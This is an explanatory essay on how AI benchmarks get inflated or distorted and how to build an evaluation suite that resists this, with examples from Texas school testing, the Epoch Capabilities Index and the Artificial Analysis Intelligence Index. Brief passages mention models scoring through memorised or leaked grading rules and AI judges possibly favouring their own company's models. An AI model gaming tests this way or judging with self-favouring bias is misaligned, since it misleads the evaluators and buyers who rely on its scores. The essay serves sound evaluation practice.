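AI developers' move from SWE-bench Verified to its successors was a similar change of test, but running newer models on the old benchmark would not repeat the experiment. The third-graders of 1990 were different children from those of 1986 and had not prepared for the old test, whereas a new model may still have the old benchmark's answers in its training data. An equivalent check would need fresh replicas of both the retired and current benchmarks. If newer models had improved much more on the current benchmark than on either replica, that would suggest the gain was specific to the benchmark in use.

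### Texas and the national assessment

In the 1990s, Texas rated its schools by their pupils' results on a state test, the TAAS. Scores rose quickly, and politicians cited them as proof of successful reform. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared these gains with Texas pupils' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of pupils in many states. Schools had little reason to prepare for the national test because its results had no consequences for them.

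The gains on the state test were several times larger than those on the national one. On the national test, Texas improved more than the country as a whole in fourth-grade mathematics, but not in fourth-grade reading or eighth-grade mathematics. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour was shrinking fast on the state test, but on the national test it was larger and growing slightly.

Some of the difference may be legitimate, because the state test followed the Texas curriculum and pupils could have learned more of what Texas chose to teach without improving as much on a broader test. The gap on the state test would also have narrowed if the test was too easy for the strongest pupils, who would then have had little room to gain points. Even if both explanations are right, they don't show that Texas pupils improved in general as much as their state scores did. The disagreement about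 the gap also shows that pressure on a test can distort comparisons between groups as well as raise scores.

### When effort moves to the measured task

Even when test scores are accurate, pupils can lose out if teachers neglect what the test doesn't cover. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled this problem with an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure some of them better than others. The worker decides how to divide their effort, knowing how each measure affects their pay. In one of the paper's examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

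In a simplified version with invented numbers, a teacher is happy to prepare lessons for 10 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them between tested and untested skills. Working T hours is as bad for her as losing (T − 10)²/2 in pay. The benefit to pupils is the square root of her hours on tested skills plus the square root of her hours on untested ones.

Without a bonus, the teacher works 10 hours and divides them equally between tested and untested skills, as the school asks. Suppose the school then offers a bonus of 2 for each hour's worth of progress on tested skills. After T hours, she would need about T − 10 in extra pay to work one more, so she stops at 12 hours, when that amount reaches 2. An hour on untested skills is just as tiring but earns no bonus, so she spends all 12 hours on tested skills.

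| Bonus | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 per hour, tested skills only | 12 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 2 per hour, both | 6 | 6 | 4.9 |

The bonus for tested skills makes the teacher work harder and really improves those skills, but pupils are worse off than with no bonus. Coverage narrows without score inflation. The arrangement in the third row would be best, but it requires a way to measure the other skills.

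Real teachers care about their pupils and wouldn't drop untested skills entirely. Holmström and Milgrom's general result is less extreme. When tasks compete for a worker's effort, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards for the others should be, and in some cases a fixed wage is best.

In AI development, the developer is in the teacher's position, and the bonus is the publicity and sales that come from a high benchmark score. The result applies if the tasks compete for resources. If training a model to fix bugs also makes it better at writing documentation, then rewarding bug fixes helps both. If the two need separate data and staff, a popular bug-fixing benchmark will draw resources away from documentation.

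Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to some workers and the rest to others, so that strong rewards for the first group don't draw the second away from their work. An AI company could do this by giving a separate team a fixed budget for abilities that the popular benchmarks leave out. The managers who set that budget would still have a reason to favor the benchmarks, so this protects the neglected work only as long as they don't cut the budget.

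## Assembling an evaluation suite that resists concentration

Every kind of test has faults, so an evaluator needs several kinds with different faults. The later steps below depend on the earlier ones. For instance, a buyer must decide how large a difference in scores would change the purchase before working out how many tasks to run.

1. State the decision and the smallest difference that would change it. This limits coverage narrowing, because the decision determines which kinds of work the suite must include. It costs little except the time people spend agreeing on what matters.
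2. Choose measures whose errors differ, such as automatic tests and human review. A quirk that favours one system on one measure then has less effect on the final order, which reduces rank distortion. The cost is that the order depends more on how the evaluator weights the measures.
3. Keep some items secret. This reduces score inflation from leaks, but outsiders can't check secret items for mistakes.
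4. Limit feedback. An overall score gives developers less to overfit to than a score for every task, but it also tells them less about what to fix.
5. Renew the items on a schedule, so that inflation from a leak or from tuning doesn't last. New items are expensive, and scores from before and after a change aren't directly comparable.
6. Audit a random sample of tasks, including some that the systems passed. Faulty tests can distort both scores and rankings. Audits need skilled people: OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks took at least 828 individual reviews.
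7. Decide in advance when to retire each test. Retiring a saturated test reduces rank distortion, but it also interrupts the record of progress.

### Comparing the main designs

| Design | What it protects against | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Answers copied from the web | Faults that outsiders can't see, and leaks through the companies that run the models |
| Regularly renewed set | Old leaks | Training on similar questions, and changes in difficulty |
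| Newly written tasks | Old leaks and borrowed, unfair tests | Small size, and new leaks after publication |
| Human review of a sample | Work that passes the tests but that nobody would use | Preferences the reviewers share |
| Tests built by the user | A mismatch with the user's own work | Small size, and tuning by the user's own staff |

### Who holds a private test

Testing a closed model means sending even a private test's questions to servers the model's developer controls. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, uses no-training or zero-retention terms wherever a provider offers them, but an evaluator has to trust the provider to keep to them. To let readers judge the test, M-GATE publishes its method, its results and 10 to 20 unused grammar sentences per language.

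Some tests publish their questions but keep the answers secret. CritPt, a set of physics problems, does this and grades models on its own server. A model can't memorise answers that nobody has published, but a developer could still pay experts to solve the questions, then train a model on their solutions.

There is little direct evidence of how much keeping test questions secret improves the accuracy of evaluations. The saturation study included too few private benchmarks to settle this. GSM1k shows that new secret questions can expose inflated scores, but not how long those questions stay useful.

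Developers hold some private tests themselves. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) writes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for rivals' models and did not describe the tasks. Because OpenAI gains from a high score, controlled the test and decided whether to publish the result, the score does not help in choosing between vendors.

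An independent evaluator can also have a conflict of interest if a developer pays for the test or sees its questions. The developer can prepare for questions it has seen, and an evaluator that relies on the developer's money has a reason not to investigate. Funding matters less when outsiders can repeat the work. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates AI models, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it. But Epoch owns the index and publishes its code, so anyone can check the calculation, which outsiders can't do with a private test.

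The holder of a private test should disclose who paid for it and who has seen the questions or answers. It should also keep a randomly chosen part of the test hidden from all developers. Suppose a funder's model leads its rivals by 8 points on the part the funder has seen and by 1 point on the hidden part. If both parts are large, the difference suggests that the funder's access inflated the model's score.

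### Renewed and newly written tests

LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contest sites and records their dates, so an evaluator can limit a test to problems published after the model was trained. LiveBench, which covers several subjects, also adds new questions regularly. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that suggests why new questions help. In two older sets of programming exercises, models' performance differed by 32–62.5% between the exercises most similar to their training data and the least similar. Part of the gap may reflect difficulty, because common exercises are often easy. Wu and colleagues' half-question test of Qwen is clearer evidence that old questions leak into training data.

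Developers can still train on problems similar to the new contest problems, which still test only contest programming. The new problems may also be harder or easier than the old ones. As with the altered DeepSWE tasks, running older models that can't have seen either edition would show how much the difficulty has changed.

Newly written tasks go further, because their writers can also write fairer tests, as DeepSWE did. However, suites of new tasks are small. AA-Briefcase, a private suite that Artificial Analysis built from simulated business projects, has 91 tasks from only four projects. If results on tasks from the same project correlate at 0.1 (an illustrative figure), the 91 tasks measure performance about as precisely as 29 independent ones would.

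### Human review and the user's own tasks

Reviewers can catch faults that automatic tests miss, as METR's study of project maintainers showed. Scores averaged across many reviewers can also be stable. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), 47 people graded open-ended answers in six domains against expert references, and leaving out any one grader changed no model's average by more than 0.8 percentage points. However, this check can't detect a preference that most graders share, and the study didn't cover code.

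The evidence for tests that users build themselves is mostly indirect. In METR's study, the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions varied so much between projects that an average would have misled at least one of them. A company that tests on its own tasks avoids this problem, and vendors have little reason to train on a test that only one customer uses. But its staff may keep adjusting the settings of the assistant they prefer until it does well.

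### The cost of diverse tasks

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) found that the more the tasks in a suite disagree about which models are best, the more easily its overall ranking changes. They measure disagreement, which they call diversity, as

W = 1 − 12Σ / (n²(m³ − m))

for n tasks and m models. To get Σ, add up each model's ranks over all the tasks, subtract the average of these totals from each, and add the squares of the differences. W is 0 if every task ranks the models identically, and close to 1 if the rankings are random.

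Their other measure, sensitivity, is how much the overall ranking can change while each task's ranking of the models stays the same. For suites that average scores, they replaced some of each task's labels with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their order. They then searched for the mix of replacements that changed the overall ranking most, and recorded the share of model pairs that swapped places.

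On SuperGLUE, a suite of similar language tasks, W was 0.13 and 12% of pairs could swap. On the more varied Open LLM Leaderboard, W was 0.82 and 54% could swap. Across all suites that average scores, the two measures correlated at 0.96.

These are worst cases, because the search could randomise up to 99% of a task's labels, which almost removes the task. When the search had to keep at least half of each task's labels, only 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could swap places. Randomising labels has the same effect on the ranking as giving a task less weight, so the result mainly shows that weights matter more when tasks disagree. An evaluator should fix the weights before seeing any scores and check whether the winner stays first under other reasonable weights.

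Other suites rank models by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Adding a weaker model can then reverse the order of two better ones, as in this invented example:

| Tasks | Order of A and B | Order after adding C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| 4 and 5 | B, A | B, C, A |

Without C, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 40%. With C, A still wins 60%, because it beats each rival on three of the five tasks. But B beats C on every task, so its win rate rises to 70% and it takes first place. C comes last, and A and B keep the same order on each task as before. W for the three models is 0.72.

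C may be somewhat relevant, because comparing A with C shows that A does badly enough on tasks 4 and 5 to lose to a weak model, which the order of A and B alone didn't reveal. But a buyer choosing between A and B would want to learn this from their scores, without depending on whether somebody submitted C.

Comparing A and B directly avoids the problem, but direct comparisons may not produce a ranking. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks in which model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five. They adapt Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, to show that no rule based only on the order of models on each task can always give a consistent ranking while respecting unanimous agreement, preventing one task from deciding everything and ordering each pair of models without regard to the others. *Beyond Arrow* (2026)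 considers only suites whose task rankings follow certain patterns, for which all these conditions can hold together.

Averaging scores with fixed weights keeps the order of two models independent of any third model, but it is easier to rig than mean win rate. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on, using the benchmark's own data, to take first place. The median model would need training on 13 of BIG-Bench Hard's 24 tasks if the suite averaged scores, and 22 if it used mean win rate. For MMLU's 57 subjects, the figures were 16 and 44.5. Raising one very low score can lift an average a lot, whereas a win counts the same whatever its margin.

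The calculation assumes that training on a task's data puts the model first on that task. It also includes every model in the table, many of them far from the top, whereas a strong model would usually need fewer tasks. A public leaderboard with published questions has good reason to use win rates, but a buyer comparing two finalists on secret tasks can use a weighted average.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

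Averages also require every model to have taken the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. It combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α, the slope, is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the values together from the table of scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

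Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models better near 145, but it can hardly distinguish among models far above that level or among models far below it. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

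This method can link models that are years apart, and a saturated benchmark automatically has less influence on the estimates for the best models. A leak that raises every model's score on one benchmark by a similar amount makes the benchmark look easier and hardly changes the models' order, but a leak that helps only newer models makes them look more capable than they are. The formula also has no term for errors that several benchmarks share, so such errors can make the published uncertainty too small.

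Summarising a model with one number also hides its strengths and weaknesses. The post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so no single scale of difficulty fits both, and it estimates four abilities instead. A single number can mislead a buyer choosing a coding assistant, because a high Epoch Capabilities Index score may come largely from mathematics.

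### When a composite index becomes a target

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of about ten tests, and developers and business customers follow it closely. Because the weights are published, developers can calculate how much a gain on each test would raise their score. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has a weight of 10%. If memorised grading rules inflated a model's score on that test by 14 points, the upper estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its index score would rise by 1.4 points. In one September 2026 version of the index, the top four models were within 3 points of each other.

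That possibility doesn't show that any developer has trained its models for the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) takes the risk seriously, though, and gives preventing gaming as a reason for using more private tests. The version history lists nine versions in 2026, including these:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | Removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench; added tests of office work, factual knowledge and physics |
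| 4.1 (June) | Gave more weight to tasks with many steps; removed IFBench, a test of following instructions |
| 4.2 (September) | Removed GPQA Diamond as saturated; doubled the weight of private tests to 40% |
| 4.3 (September) | Moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0; raised the weight of private tests to 45% |
| 5.0 (October) | Removed Humanity's Last Exam and three other tests; added harder coding and science tests |

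By November, Artificial Analysis had changed or removed all ten tests in the January version of its Intelligence Index. Frequent replacement makes the index harder to prepare for and keeps it able to distinguish between the best models. In January, the top scores on two of the tests it removed were already 90% (MMLU-Pro) and 97% (AIME 2025), according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

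The drawback is that scores from different versions aren't comparable. Claude Opus 5 had 63 points in August and 51 in September because the index had changed. Anyone quoting a score should give its version and date, as Raschka (2026) does in *AA Intelligence Index*, which has a separate entry for each version. Artificial Analysis had delayed changes to keep the index stable during major launches, but then decided that the models were improving too fast to wait.

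Private tests don't remove every source of shared error. For much of AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, AI judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare the models' work. Using judges from three companies limits the advantage any one company gets, but each judge may still favour its own company's models, and other developers have no judge on the panel.

### A worked suite for choosing a coding assistant

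Suppose a company with 200 programmers is deciding whether to replace its coding assistant, A, for a year. It decides that switching would be worth the disruption if a rival completed 7 percentage points more of the company's tasks than A. Except for the size of DeepSWE, the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Part of the suite | Size | Who can see it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE's published results | 113 tasks | Everyone | Choosing a rival, B, to test; no weight in the final decision |
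| Open tasks from the company's own work | 100 tasks | Vendors and the company's staff | Setting up both assistants |
| Sealed tasks from the company's own work | 240 coding tasks and 60 documentation tasks | The testing team | The final comparison |
| Blind review | Both assistants' code for 120 of the sealed tasks | Programmers outside the testing team | Checking the automatic tests |

The company keeps 300 of its 400 tasks sealed. It draws them from changes to its software made after both models' training ended. Programmers may have used A to write older changes, so A's vendor may already have those solutions. The testing team also removes later changes from the project's history, writes tests of what the software should do, and runs both assistants under zero-retention terms. Programmers grade the documentation without knowing which assistant wrote it. Each vendor gets one overall score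 after the decision.

Both assistants attempt the same tasks, so one's lead over the other depends only on the tasks that one completes and the other doesn't. If these make up a fraction q of n tasks, the lead has a standard error of about √(q/n). A lead must exceed 1.96 times that to count as a difference with 95% confidence. The table gives this margin in percentage points.

| Sealed tasks | q = 10% | q = 20% | q = 30% |
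|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 10.7 |
| 300 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

The company expects q to be about 20%, so with 300 tasks, a lead of more than 5.1 points counts. If B's true lead is 7 points, the test has a better than three in four chance of showing a lead above that threshold. The 60 documentation tasks alone could reveal only a difference of more than about 11 points, but that is enough to catch a serious weakness.

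Before running anything, the company decides to switch if B's lead on the sealed tasks is above the margin and the reviewers don't clearly prefer A. B completes 66% of the sealed tasks and A completes 58%, a lead of 8 points. The reviewers would accept 50% of B's code and 47% of A's. With 120 tasks and disagreement on 30% of them, the margin for the review is 9.8 points, so the 3-point difference neither confirms nor contradicts the test results. The company switches to B. If B had led by 3 points on the sealed tasks, the company would have kept A.

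If each task takes two hours to prepare, the 400 tasks take 800 hours. Reviewing 240 pieces of code for 20 minutes each adds 80 hours, for a total of about half a year's work for one programmer. That is reasonable for a company with 200 programmers but not for one with ten. With 100 sealed tasks, the smaller company could detect only leads of about 9 points or more, and might do better to choose on price.

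Every three months, the company moves the 75 oldest sealed tasks to the open set and replaces them with new ones, so the whole sealed set changes within a year. It also decides in advance what to do in three situations:

- If both assistants complete over 90% of the tasks and the gap between them is within the margin, it retires the set and writes harder tasks. If they tie at 40%, it keeps the set. Akhtar and colleagues call a tie well below the ceiling stagnation, and later models may separate again.
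- If an audit of 50 randomly chosen tasks finds five or more faulty ones, it audits the whole set before using it again. Five out of 50 is compatible with a true fault rate anywhere from 3% to 22%, so the sample alone can't show whether the set is worth repairing.
- If a vendor obtains sealed tasks, or an assistant states a grading rule that appears only in the hidden tests, it replaces the affected tasks immediately and reruns the comparison without them.
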